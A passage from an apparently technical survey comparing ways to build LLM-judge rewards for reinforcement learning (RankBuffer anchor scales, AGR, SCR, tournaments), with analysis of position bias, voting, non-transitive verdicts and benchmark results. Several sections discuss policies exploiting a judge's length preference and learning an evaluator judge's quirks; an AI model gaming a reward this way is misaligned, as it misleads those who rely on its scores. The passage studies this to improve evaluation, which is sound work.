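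*RankBuffer* thus uses references but gives a ranking-based reward, the reverse of AGR. Its mean reward before the format bonus is always zero, so it doesn't measure progress. If all eight responses land above the highest anchor, the judge ranks all eight in one call, as if there were no anchors, so their rewards still differ and the policy still gets a signal. That ranking may be less accurate, because ordering eight long texts at once is harder than ordering two or three.

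### How the scale follows the policy

After ranking a group, the program updates the prompt's anchors by three rules:

- If any response landed below the lowest anchor, the worst of them becomes the new lowest anchor. If any landed above the highest, the best of them becomes the new highest. Each end can grow by at most one anchor per epoch.
- If three or more responses landed between the same two anchors, the middle one becomes a new anchor there. With an even number, the program takes the lower of the two middle ones.
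- If the intervals on both sides of an anchor stay empty for three epochs in a row, the program removes it. It never removes the lowest or highest anchor.

In the example, none of these rules would apply. If the highest anchor had a quality of 1.5 instead of 3, A would rank above it and become the new top of the scale.

The experiments trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts for four epochs. An anchor can't be removed before the end of the third epoch, so removals could affect only the fourth. These runs therefore test the rules for adding anchors much more than the rule for removing them.

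The average buffer grew from 4 anchors to 5.4 after the first epoch and 7.5 after the fourth. Policy responses that had been placed above the highest anchor made up 71% of the top tenth of the scale after the first epoch and 82% after the fourth. The Nectar answers moved towards the lower end.

The paper plausibly interprets this as a sign that the policy was improving, but most of the takeover happened in the first epoch. By then the average buffer had only five anchors, so the top tenth was little more than the best anchor for each prompt. For about seven prompts in ten, the policy must have beaten the best Nectar answer on its first attempt, at least according to the judge. The original references were too weak for this policy almost from the start, and the rule for extending the scale corrected that without anyone having to find better ones.

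The scale could also preserve mistakes. The judge never compares a stored anchor with its neighbours again, so an overrated response can stay in the wrong place and distort later placements. Like any moving reference, the scale could also prolong the effects of a judge's bias toward long answers.

### Which parts of the method matter

*RankBuffer* reports that its full method averaged 57.27 over four tests of chat and writing. Without fine ranking, responses in the same interval shared their average rank, and the average score fell to 54.34. Scores fell on all four tests, while removing fine ranking saved only about 16% of the judge calls. This suggests that the policy needs a reward that also identifies the best of several similar responses, not just the interval each belongs to.

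Removing the text of the anchors lowered the score far more, from 82.80 to 51.93 on AlpacaEval2. The judge saw only the anchors' labels, in order, and had to place each response without knowing what any position on the scale stood for. Fine ranking was still in use, but it can't correct the judge's mistake when a response is put in the wrong interval.

The case for updating the anchors is weaker. The paper tested this with Nectar anchors and with anchors taken from the policy itself. To select the policy's anchors, the judge ranks its first eight responses to a prompt in one call, and the program keeps those ranked 1, 3, 6 and 8.

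| Average score | Anchors from Nectar | Anchors from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Four anchors at first, updated throughout | 57.27 | 55.34 |
| Four anchors at first, frozen after the first epoch | 55.01 | 56.54 |
| Two anchors at first, updated throughout | 56.10 | 55.72 |
| Seven anchors at first, updated throughout | 56.40 | 57.24 |

Freezing the scale lowered performance by 2.3 points with Nectar anchors but raised it by 1.2 points with the policy's own responses as anchors. The program froze the Nectar scale after the first epoch, when the policy's responses already occupied most of the top places, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with the Nectar answers alone.

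Starting with more anchors didn't consistently help either. Four was the best number for anchors from Nectar but the worst for the policy's own. Differences of one or two points in this table are probably noise, and the 2.9-point loss without fine ranking isn't much larger.

In another version, a language model chose four anchors after each step. This version scored 56.60 and used 13% more calls than the simple rules. When the model was also given the next epoch's responses before choosing, the score fell to 54.98.

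Qwen3-30B-A3B produced all of these scores and was also the judge in training, so a policy that had learned this judge's particular preferences would score well on the tests too. The version with the policy's own anchors isn't fully independent of Nectar, because another model wrote the judging criteria for each prompt after reading the seven Nectar answers.

### Counting the calls

The table gives the number of judge calls per group, assuming one call per comparison unless the method judges each pair in both orders.

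| Method | 8 responses | 64 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One reference | 8 | 64 |
| AGR with eight anchors | 64 | 512 |
| All pairs (SCR) | 28 | 2,016 |
| *Tournament-GRPO*, three tournaments of pairs | 21 | 189 |
| *ArenaRL*, one order per match | 14 | 126 |
| *ArenaRL*, both orders | 28 | 252 |
| *RankBuffer* | about 9 | 64, plus one per shared interval |

The figure for *RankBuffer* comes from its experiments, which used 36,861 calls for 4,000 groups, or 9.2 per group. The version without fine ranking used about 7.8, slightly under eight because the count leaves out failed requests, so fine ranking added only about one and a half calls per group. The paper's own version of AGR, with the seven Nectar answers as anchors, needed about twice as many calls as comparing all pairs.

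However, some calls use more tokens than others. A judge that places a response on a scale has to read all the anchors each time. *RankBuffer* used about 2,400 tokens per call, compared with about 1,900 for its version of Tournament-GRPO. It therefore used only 44% fewer tokens in total, despite making 56% fewer calls.

The number of calls is an even worse guide to training time. In *Tournament-GRPO*, training took 60 hours with one tournament per group and 68 hours with three, although three tournaments need three times as many calls. Four tournaments and comparing all pairs both need 28 calls, but training took 73 hours with the tournaments and 89 hours with all pairs. Scoring responses one at a time needs one more call than a single tournament, yet training took only about 11 hours.

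Running time depends partly on which calls can run in parallel. With enough copies of the judge, AGR and SCR can make all their comparisons for a group at once. *RankBuffer* has to finish placing the responses before it can rank those that share an interval. A knockout of eight has three rounds that must run in sequence, and the seeding in *ArenaRL* adds a fourth stage. Repeated tournaments are independent and can run in parallel, which may be why the second and third added so little time.

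## Correcting for a judge that is biased or contradicts itself

A judge's verdict may depend on the order of the responses, change when the same pair is judged again, contradict the judge's other verdicts, or favour something irrelevant such as length. These errors affect reference-based and ranking-based rewards differently, and correcting one error can make another worse.

### Position bias

Many judges favour whichever response is in a particular position. The usual test is to judge a pair in both orders and count how often the preferred text changes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) did this with 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where eight judges compared answers containing advertisements, the average error was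 31.4% and the best judge's was 24.4%. Long texts seem especially hard. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 55.6% for GPT-5.2 on one dataset.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) audited 21 judges and measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and small models generally did worst. A judge can score well on this measure and still be inconsistent, because changes of verdict in opposite directions cancel out. The finding about small models matters for *RRC*, whose judges have only 3 or 8 billion parameters.

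The direction of the bias is hard to predict. *BayesJudge* (2026) had Claude-Haiku-4.5 compare summaries in both orders. Of the 908 pairs on which its verdicts were inconsistent, it chose whichever summary came second on 794 and whichever came first on one. The direction can also reverse for the same judge when the texts change. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), when GPT-5.4-mini's two verdicts on a pair disagreed, it had favoured the first text 97% of the time on school reading texts and 3% of the time on student essays.

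The bias is strongest when two texts are close in quality. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict after the two texts swapped places for 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. Brocai and Becker argue that errors on close pairs do little harm, because exchanging two nearly equal texts barely changes a long ranking. This argument is less reassuring in training, where all the responses in a group come from the same policy and are often close in quality, and GRPO scales up even small differences between their rewards.

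### Where to put the policy's response

The table uses the earlier example of four responses with qualities 2, 1, 0 and −1 and a reference of quality 0.5. It assumes that the judge treats whichever answer is shown first as one point better than it is. The advantages are for a reward equal to the probability of beating the reference.

| Placement of the response | Judge calls | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
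| Any (judge without position bias) | 4 | 1.32 | 0.51 | −0.51 | −1.32 |
| Always second | 4 | 1.48 | 0.30 | −0.64 | −1.15 |
| Random, in an unlucky draw | 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Both orders, averaged | 8 | 1.33 | 0.48 | −0.48 | −1.33 |

In *Writing-RL*, Lei and colleagues always put the policy's response second. They assume that the judge favours the first position, so the policy has to write a better answer to win. Using one fixed order also avoids a second call to the judge. In this example, it has exactly the same effect as raising the reference's quality from 0.5 to 1.5. Every response in the group has the same handicap, so their ranking doesn't change.

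However, the handicap may be the wrong size or in the wrong direction. If the judge favours the second position, where the response is placed, the reference becomes easier to beat. A judge that almost always chose the second text would give nearly every response a win, and the reward would saturate. A short test with swapped pairs from the training task would show which way the bias goes.

Wang and colleagues assign the positions at random in each comparison, which requires no extra computation. The bias averages out over many comparisons, but within a single group it becomes noise. In the unlucky draw in the table, A and B are second while C and D are first. C then gets the same reward as A, and B the same as D. This exact draw occurs in one group out of 16, but B is second and C first in a quarter of groups, and C gets a higher reward than B in all of them. With a single reference, a fixed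 position is therefore better than a random one under GRPO, as long as the bias isn't strong enough to saturate the reward.

In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues judge each pair in both orders and add up the scores. This brings the advantages close to those an unbiased judge would give, but it doubles the number of calls. If the judge outputs only a verdict and chooses the same position both times, each response gets one win, so they tie. For a group of eight, this method takes 28 calls, enough for self-competitive ranking (SCR) to compare every pair once.

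Each comparison has to show one response first, so SCR can't put every response second. If the program always showed the response with the lower number first, a strongly biased judge would rank the group by number. Random placement avoids this, but over seven comparisons one response may be first twice and another five times. With no extra calls to the judge, a program could instead arrange the pairs so that each response is first three or four times, much as chess tournaments balance the colours.

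Anchor-guided ranking (AGR) permits an even simpler solution. The program could show half of the anchors before the response and half after it, and keep each anchor's position the same for the whole group. Every response would then get the same mix of advantages and disadvantages from position.

Swapping is less practical for judges that read a whole group at once, since eight texts have 40,320 possible orders. In *RankBuffer*, the anchors must also stay in order from worst to best.

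When the responses are placed in random order, the first position should win about half of the comparisons, so you can detect a consistent position bias from the training log without running any extra comparisons. Over 1,000 comparisons, a first-position win rate below 47% or above 53% would be unlikely to occur by chance.

### Random error and majority voting

A judge that samples its reasoning may reach a different verdict each time it reads the same pair. Zhang and colleagues found this kind of noise in pointwise scores. When they repeatedly scored the same group of agent responses, the scores varied about as much between readings as between responses.

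One wrong verdict changes the reward most when there is a single reference, because it flips the reward between 0 and 1. With eight references, it changes the reward by only an eighth of its range.

Majority voting reduces random error by collecting several verdicts on each pair and keeping the more frequent one. If each verdict has a 70% chance of being right, a majority of eight is right about 81% of the time and wrong 6% of the time, with 4–4 ties making up the rest. If each verdict has only a 52% chance of being right, the majority is right 41% of the time and wrong 32% of the time, and 27% of votes are ties. Voting therefore helps most when the judge has a fairly clear preference but its reasoning sometimes leads to the opposite verdict. Wang and colleagues' SCR algorithm breaks ties using the arbitrary order in which the program lists the responses, but a ninth vote would prevent ties.

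They tested eight votes with both of their methods. These are the win rates on AlpacaEval2 for the Llama policy that reasons before answering:

| Method and judge | One vote | Eight votes |
|---|---|---|
| SCR, 3B | 36.4 | 37.8 |
| SCR, 8B | 38.7 | 40.0 |
| AGR, 3B | 35.8 | 37.5 |
| AGR, 8B | 39.4 | 41.3 |

Each gain is small enough to be chance, but the score rose in 38 of 40 comparisons across five benchmarks, two judges, both methods, and policies with and without reasoning. More votes kept improving the results, though by less and less. With the 8-billion-parameter judge, eight votes lengthened training by 2.0 hours for SCR and 1.2 hours for AGR.

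The SCR runs with eight votes also repair contradictory verdicts, so their gains aren't due to voting alone. AGR has no such repair, so its gains of 1.7 and 1.9 points are a better estimate of the effect of voting.

Voting can't correct an error that the judge makes consistently, and may make it worse. Wang and colleagues describe their votes as repeated queries with identical inputs, which, taken literally, means that the two responses stay in the same positions for all eight votes. In the example above, B is slightly better than the reference but has only a 38% chance of winning a vote when it is shown second. With eight votes in that order, it wins a majority only 14% of the time and ties 21% of the time. Showing B first in four of the votes and second in the other four would correct most of this error without more queries.

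Repeated votes are also useless if the judge always gives the same output for the same input. The judge in *RankBuffer* works this way, so only a change to the input, such as swapping the responses, can produce a different verdict.

### When the verdicts form a cycle

Verdicts can also contradict one another. Take three new responses, A, B and C, and suppose that eight votes on each pair give these results:

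- A beats B by 7 to 1.
- B beats C by 6 to 2.
- C beats A by 5 to 3.

Each response has one win, so counting wins ties all three.

The Kemeny rule, a method from voting theory, selects the order that contradicts the fewest votes. The order A, B, C contradicts 8 of the 24: one vote for B over A, two for C over B and five for C over A. The order C, A, B contradicts 10, and the other four contradict 12 to 16, so A, B, C is the Kemeny order.

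Wang and colleagues approximate this rule with a greedy procedure that locks in the largest majorities first. It puts A above B (a margin of six votes) and then B above C (a margin of four). This puts A above C, so the procedure discards the 5–3 majority for C over A. If the judge votes only once on each pair, all margins are equal and the procedure can't distinguish strong preferences from weak ones.

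The procedure doesn't always find the best order. Suppose A beats B by 7 to 1, B beats both C and D by 6 to 2, C and D each beat A by 6 to 2, and C beats D by 5 to 3. Once the program has fixed A above B, any order it can return overrules at least 20 votes. The order B, C, D, A overrules only 18, even though it goes against the 7-to-1 majority for A over B. For a group of eight responses, a program could check all 40,320 orders instead.

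In their ablation, removing the repair lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with the 8-billion-parameter one. The MMLU-Redux score fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points. These differences are no larger than the gains from voting, and another comparison suggests they are partly noise. If the ablation started from the eight-vote runs in the table, SCR with the larger judge would have scored 38.1 with voting but no repair, which is less than the 38.7 it scored with a single vote, although voting should have helped.

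Repairing every cycle may also be unnecessary. The repair gives A, B and C three different rewards at equal intervals, as if the votes had clearly favored that order. Counting individual votes, as *SERL* does, would give A ten and B and C seven each. A would still come first, but B and C would tie, which seems to reflect the mixed votes more fairly.

Many cycles may occur just because the judge has to choose between nearly equal responses. If all three verdicts are coin tosses, they form a cycle a quarter of the time, so a group of eight equally good responses, which contains 56 sets of three, would have 14 cycles on average. Brocai and Becker judged each pair in both orders and counted it as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. They found no pure cycles with any of their six judges on either set of texts. Most of the remaining contradictions had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but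 A beats C", which can happen when two small differences add up to a noticeable one.

Some judges contradict themselves even on pairs where position makes no difference. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the answers of three models at a time on AlpacaEval prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences were non-transitive (impossible to fit into one consistent order) on 4.0% of prompts when the models differed clearly in strength, and on 8.5% when all three were similar. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23% of prompts, whether or not the models were similar in strength. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's contradictions remained even when all three verdicts stayed the same after the order of the answers was swapped, which suggests that it sometimes applies different criteria to different pairs.

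Judging both orders instead of choosing one at random reduced non-transitivity by 17% to 44% for GPT-4-Turbo but increased it slightly for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Judging both orders used four calls per pair, while choosing one at random used only one, so some of GPT-4-Turbo's improvement may come from averaging.

Changing the judge's instructions is less promising. In the same study, a checklist reduced contradictions only a little. Asking the judge to reason first reduced position bias but made non-transitive preferences more common, and allowing it to declare ties made both problems worse. It may therefore be better to infer a tie when the judge's verdict changes after the responses are swapped than to let it declare one. *ELSPR* (2025) also concludes that new prompts help little, and instead tries to remove contradictions from the data used to train judges.

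### How one reference conceals a contradiction

Comparing every response with a single reference can't produce a cycle, because each response gets one score and scores can always be put in order. The judge's contradiction remains, but it goes undetected because the judge never compares the responses with each other.

In the three-way cycle above, whichever response is the reference, the rewards rank the other two in the opposite order from the judge's direct comparison. If C is the reference, B gets a higher reward than A, because B wins 6 of 8 votes against C and A wins 3. Yet the judge prefers A to B by 7 to 1 when it compares them directly. Similarly, A gets a higher reward than C when B is the reference, and C gets a higher reward than B when A is the reference.

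Xu and colleagues measured how much a ranking can depend on the reference. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, they ranked 20 language models by win rate against a baseline, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 lists. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two lists.

These figures may exaggerate the problem, because two almost equal models can swap ranks after a tiny change in their win rates. The study found no cycles between models after averaging over all the prompts. But training uses the order for each prompt separately, so contradictions on individual prompts do not average out before they affect an update.

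Comparing every model with every other one gave a ranking closer to human preferences than the usual method of comparing each model with a fixed baseline. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from 0.814 to 0.854. A reward based on several anchors should benefit similarly, since one unusual anchor has less influence. The benefit will be smaller if all the anchors come from one frozen policy and share its style.

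Zhang and colleagues object to ranking by a single reference for another reason. Comparing each response with the reference shows how much better or worse the response is, but can miss subtle differences between two of the policy's responses.

A developer can estimate how much the choice of reference matters by scoring the same groups of responses against two references of similar quality and counting the pairs that change order. Judging those groups twice against the same reference shows how many such changes random error causes.

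### Preferences that the policy can exploit

Suppose that the judge favours long answers, and that B in the running example is 200 words longer than the other three. If the judge treats the extra length as worth 1.5 points, B's apparent quality rises to 2.5, while A's stays at 2. Against the reference of quality 0.5, B gets 0.88 and A gets 0.82. With SCR and an otherwise error-free judge, B gets three wins and A gets two. Both constructions therefore give B the highest reward.

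None of the checks so far would detect the error. The judge prefers B in either position, its verdicts don't form a cycle, and more votes only make the preference look more certain. Changing the length of the reference doesn't help either, because it affects every response equally.

The effect can grow during training. Zhang and colleagues argue for pairwise comparison because a policy's responses become more alike as it improves, and a judge that scores them separately may then be swayed by length or chance. But a pairwise judge can have the same problem, since even a slight preference for length can decide the verdict between two equally good answers.

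Ranking doesn't remove the length bias, since *SERL* needed its length rule to keep summaries from growing. The reduced padding in *Writing-Zero* is weak evidence that references reduce this bias, because the reward model also changed.

When Xu and colleagues ranked models, comparing them all with one another did not seem to cancel the judge's length bias. They applied a statistical correction that estimates what the judge would have preferred if the two answers had been equally long, and the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.854 to 0.964. With a fixed baseline, the correction raised it from 0.814 to 0.950. Correcting for length thus improved the correlation far more than comparing all pairs did.

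Wang and colleagues use a similar length correction when they evaluate policies on AlpacaEval2, which makes it less likely that their gains come from longer answers alone. The correction doesn't remove any reward for length during training. To find out whether one construction resists length bias better, someone would have to train a policy with each, using the same judge, and compare how much longer their answers become. *RRC* and *RankBuffer* include suitable pairs of policies but report only benchmark scores and costs, not answer lengths.

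One way to look for length bias is to measure how strongly the difference in length between two responses predicts the verdict, as *Reliability without Validity* does for its 21 judges. A strong correlation doesn't prove bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. A better test is to add empty phrases to a response and see whether the judge prefers the padded version to the original.

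The simplest remedies change the reward, as *SERL* does with its length rule. With a reference-based reward, the program could instead deduct points from answers much longer than the reference. If the reference is fixed, this would discourage ever-longer answers.

A program could also use past verdicts to estimate the effects of position and length, then subtract them. This should work well for position, because random placement makes position unrelated to quality. Length is harder to correct for, because removing the judge's bias toward padding may also remove its preference for answers that are longer because they are complete.

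## What the direct comparisons of the methods found

Three papers from 2026 compare these rewards by training one starting policy several times and changing little except the reward. Wang and colleagues test self-competitive ranking (SCR) and anchor-guided ranking (AGR) against the probability reward. Zhang and colleagues compare several ways of ordering a group. *RankBuffer* reruns most of the rival methods in the same set-up. All the policies have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger models. Each score also appears to come from a single training run, so a gap of a point or two could be luck.

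### Win counts against a probability

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,000 examples, then trained it with GRPO on 7,500 open-ended prompts. The table shows results for the policy that reasons before answering, trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models. On AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2, GPT-5 compared the policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. GPT-5 wasn't used in training, so a policy couldn't score well just by learning the reward model's quirks.

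| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 | – |
| Discriminative model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
| Probability of beating the greedy response | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| SCR | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
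| AGR | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| SCR, eight votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 15.2 |
| AGR, eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

With one vote per comparison, SCR beats the probability reward by 2.9 points on AlpacaEval2 and 8.3 on WildBench, and AGR beats it by 3.6 and 9.8. Neither AlpacaEval2 lead would be convincing by itself, because the test has only 805 prompts. But across both judge sizes, both starting models, and policies with and without reasoning, SCR and AGR beat the probability reward in 59 of 60 comparisons. These comparisons aren't all independent, because each policy supplies five of the scores, but they come from 12 separately trained policies, so luck is unlikely to explain all the wins.

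The policy scored 55.4 on MMLU-Redux before reinforcement learning. Training with the probability reward lowered the score to 51.4, while training with SCR or AGR left it roughly unchanged from 55.4.

The paper's abstract gives larger gains, from 35.8 to 41.3 on AlpacaEval2 and from 8.0 to 11.2 on ArenaHardV2. AGR got the higher scores with eight votes, while the baselines had one. The best baseline on ArenaHardV2, at 8.0, was a judge that doesn't reason. With one vote, AGR's gains over the same baselines are 3.6 and 3.0 points.

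AGR also beats SCR in 25 of 30 comparisons with one vote. Wang and colleagues attribute this to AGR drawing its anchors from a frozen source. A simpler explanation may be that AGR bases its rewards on 64 verdicts per group and SCR on 28.

### The same number of calls, spent differently

SCR and AGR might perform better only because they call the judge more often. To check, Wang and colleagues gave the probability reward extra calls, so that a 3-billion-parameter judge compared each response with the greedy response several times. One version used the majority verdict and the other averaged the probabilities.

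| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, one call per response | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Majority of several verdicts | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Average of several probabilities | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| SCR | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| AGR | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

Wang and colleagues describe the number of calls as equal, but it can't have matched both methods, since AGR needs more than twice as many as SCR. The extra calls closed little of the gap. SCR and AGR still lead by at least three points on the two chat tests. On MATH-500, SCR's lead over majority voting is two questions out of 500.

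The policy trained with averaged judgments did worse than the one trained with a single call on two of the four tests. This is surprising, because a reasoning judge gives near-certain probabilities, and averaging several of them should recover some of its real uncertainty. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may be the cause. Suppose that all eight responses beat the reference, seven of them on every vote and the last on seven votes out of eight. Majority voting gives all eight the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from the group. Averaging gives the last response 0.875, and GRPO turns that one vote into an advantage of −2.65. This explanation is only a guess, and the low scores may also reflect an unlucky run.

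Wang and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from how their method combines verdicts, because a ranking preserves the structure of the whole group while averaging treats each comparison separately. This can't explain AGR's result, since AGR also adds up separate comparisons. When the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the averaged reward and AGR's reward are both roughly the share of comparisons that a response wins. The difference is that the averaged reward always compares a response with the current greedy response, while AGR compares it with eight different responses from a frozen model. The test is therefore better evidence for comparing each response with several others than for ranking as such. The modest gains that Choi and colleagues got from evenly spaced rewards alone fit this interpretation.

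### One anchor against a knockout

In all their tournament experiments, Zhang and colleagues converted the responses' ranks into the same evenly spaced rewards and varied only the ranking method. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 2,600 examples of travel planning with search tools, then trained it on 1,626 further requests with Qwen3-Max as the judge.

Their test, Open-Travel, has 50 requests for each of five tasks. Qwen3-Max and Claude-4-Sonnet compared the policy's plans with those of a strong commercial model, and the score is the policy's win rate, excluding ties. The single-anchor method in the table is the knockout's seeding stage on its own.

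| Way of ordering eight responses | Matches | Routes | Nearby places | Comparing transport | One-day trips | Longer trips | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 10.6 | 29.7 | 14.1 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 16.4 |
| One anchor | 7 | 18.0 | 41.3 | 30.9 | 31.1 | 17.6 | 27.8 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 16.9 | 69.9 | 22.9 | 34.9 | 18.1 | 32.5 |
| All pairs (round-robin) | 28 | 23.3 | 66.3 | 23.6 | 32.1 | 19.0 | 32.9 |

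Two other formats scored in between. A Swiss-system tournament, which pairs responses with equal records, reached 28.3. Double elimination, in which a response drops out after two defeats, reached 30.2 with random seeding. This format takes about as many matches as the seeded knockout, which suggests that good seeding is worth the seven matches it requires.

The knockout's lead of 4.7 points over the single anchor comes entirely from one task, finding places near a given location, so it seems to be only weak support for the objection that one reference misses subtle differences between responses. On the other four tasks, the policy averages 24.4 with the anchor, 23.2 with the knockout and 24.5 with all pairs. A win rate based on 50 requests has a sampling error of about 7 points, so the 28.6-point difference on nearby places is probably a real difference between these two policies. It is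 much less certain that the difference would appear again in a second training run. The knockout also had twice as many matches as the anchor.

The gap between ranking and pointwise scoring is much larger. With GRPO and pointwise scores, the policy stayed at its starting score of 16.4. With the knockout and groups of 16 responses, it reached 41.8. But the pointwise judge received only the final answer, while the pairwise judge also received the policy's reasoning and tool use. Some of the gain may come from this extra information.

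On a second test, which asks for research reports, the policy trained with the knockout produced a valid answer 99% of the time, while the one trained with pointwise scores did so only 17% of the time. The test has 100 requests, so the pointwise policy's win rate of 25.2% is based on about 17 answers. Zhang and colleagues also compared the methods on ordinary writing tasks, which involve no tool use. The policy averaged 72.2 before reinforcement learning, 73.6 after pointwise GRPO and 80.3 after training with the knockout. The gap on these tasks makes it less likely that the judge's access to tool calls explains the whole difference between the methods.

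### The rival methods under one set-up

*RankBuffer* has the widest comparison. Each run trained Qwen3-8B for 200 steps on the same 1,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt and Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. The pointwise judge graded each response from 0 to 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average | Judge calls (thousands) | Judge tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
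| None (before reinforcement learning) | 31.1 | 9.3 | 37.2 | 62.5 | 35.03 | – | – |
| Pointwise scores with GRPO | 72.7 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 65.4 | 53.06 | 31 | 25 |
| AGR, seven Nectar anchors | 71.7 | 23.3 | 46.6 | 64.8 | 51.61 | 219 | 201 |
| All pairs, ranked by win rate | 81.8 | 27.0 | 47.9 | 68.8 | 56.38 | 103 | 188 |
| Three unseeded tournaments | 80.8 | 29.5 | 48.9 | 68.2 | 56.82 | 84 | 157 |
| Ordered scale of anchors | 82.8 | 30.2 | 48.8 | 67.3 | 57.27 | 37 | 89 |
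| Seeded knockout | 82.2 | 30.3 | 49.9 | 67.5 | 57.47 | 101 | 155 |
| SCR | 82.9 | 29.8 | 49.4 | 68.7 | 57.71 | 104 | 201 |

SCR's first place means little, because a nearly identical method has an average 1.3 points lower. That method, called "all pairs" in the table, also compares every pair and ranks the responses by their wins, and it differs from SCR mainly in how it handles ties and empty responses. If such similar methods can end up that far apart, the data can't rank the top five. But all five beat pointwise GRPO by more than three points, and the ordered scale does about as well as the others with far fewer calls.

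The lead over pointwise scoring should be treated with some caution because the training judge was also the evaluator. The policy's score rose from 31 to as much as 83 on AlpacaEval2, but by only about six points on WritingBench. Presumably the policy learned, in part, this particular judge's preferences. This doesn't necessarily favour one ranking method over another, but it does favour any method that trains the policy to match the judge's preferences more closely. The overlap is smaller in the work of Zhang and colleagues, where Qwen3-Max was the training judge and one of two evaluators. They also found 73.9% agreement between the automatic verdicts and human ones.

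Pointwise scoring also used only an eighth of SCR's tokens, and the comparison has no run in which the judge scores each response several times. The training algorithm also matters. With Dr.GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the same pointwise judge averaged 45.60, which is 7.5 points less than with GRPO and a bigger difference than the one between pointwise GRPO and SCR. Leaving out the division makes most updates smaller, so the policy may have moved less in 200 steps. Ranking could make the policy move more, because it never leaves a group without an update.

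At least one of the reported token totals is probably wrong. AGR and SCR have the same total, 200,817,235, although AGR made more than twice as many calls. That works out at 1,930 tokens per call for SCR, close to the 1,873 for the unseeded tournaments, but only 917 for AGR. The AGR total is therefore more likely to be the mistake, and its true total may have been considerably higher.

### Why anchor-guided ranking did well once and badly once

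AGR was usually the best method in Wang and colleagues' experiments. In the rerun, it scored 6.1 points lower than SCR and also did worse than pointwise scoring, which used a seventh as many calls.

Wang and colleagues used eight responses sampled from a frozen reference policy as anchors, while the rerun used the seven ranked answers that the Nectar dataset supplies for each prompt. *RankBuffer* explains that Wang and colleagues hadn't specified a public model as the reference policy. But Qwen3-8B, the rerun's starting policy, is public and would have been a closer match.

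The Nectar answers were probably too weak, because in the run with the ordered scale the policy seems to have beaten even the best of them on most prompts during the first epoch. AGR would then have saturated in many groups, while SCR could still rank the responses.

The ordered scale without fine ranking scored 2.7 points more than AGR on average, which fits this explanation. In this variant, a response's reward depends only on where it falls among the anchors, much as in AGR, but the anchors are updated as the policy changes. The gain doesn't isolate the effect of updating the anchors, because the judge in this variant also reads all of them together and in order.

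That AGR saturated is still an inference. To confirm it, one would need to know in how many groups all eight responses beat all seven anchors. Other experiments also suggest that weak references are usually less costly than this. Lei and colleagues lost only about 0.2 points by using the policy's initial answers instead of stronger ones. Xu and colleagues, in their unified pairwise framework, varied the quality of a stored reference directly. They sampled several responses from the starting policy and kept one according to the scores of a pointwise reward model:

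| Reference kept | Average score after training |
|---|---|
| Worst of 5 | 40.1 |
| A single sample | 39.2 |
| Best of 5 | 40.7 |
| Best of 10 | 41.1 |
| Best of 15 | 41.4 |
| Best of 30 | 41.7 |
| Best of 40 | 41.3 |
| Best of 50 | 41.2 |

Even deliberately poor references lowered the score by only 1.6 points compared with the best setting. Using a single sample as the reference lowered it further, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the sample's quality varying more between prompts. They suggest the scores fall after 30 because the reward model starts to pick responses it overrates. All these references came from the starting policy, so the policy had to improve before it could surpass them. It was already better than many of the Nectar answers when training began.

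Freezing the anchors doesn't seem to have been the problem in itself, since *RankBuffer* did well with anchors that came from the policy and stayed frozen after the first epoch. But that version still used fine ranking, which can separate responses even when they all beat every anchor.

The remaining explanations are guesses. The judge in the rerun always gave the same verdict for the same input, so random variation could not separate responses that were all better than the anchors. Qwen3-8B also seems to have improved more during training than Llama did, which would make any fixed set of anchors obsolete sooner. Chance is a less likely explanation, because AGR trails every ranking method on all four tests. Using seven anchors instead of eight can hardly matter. A rerun with eight responses from Qwen3-8B as the anchors would show whether using Nectar caused AGR's weaker results.

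### Pointwise judges that learn from pairs

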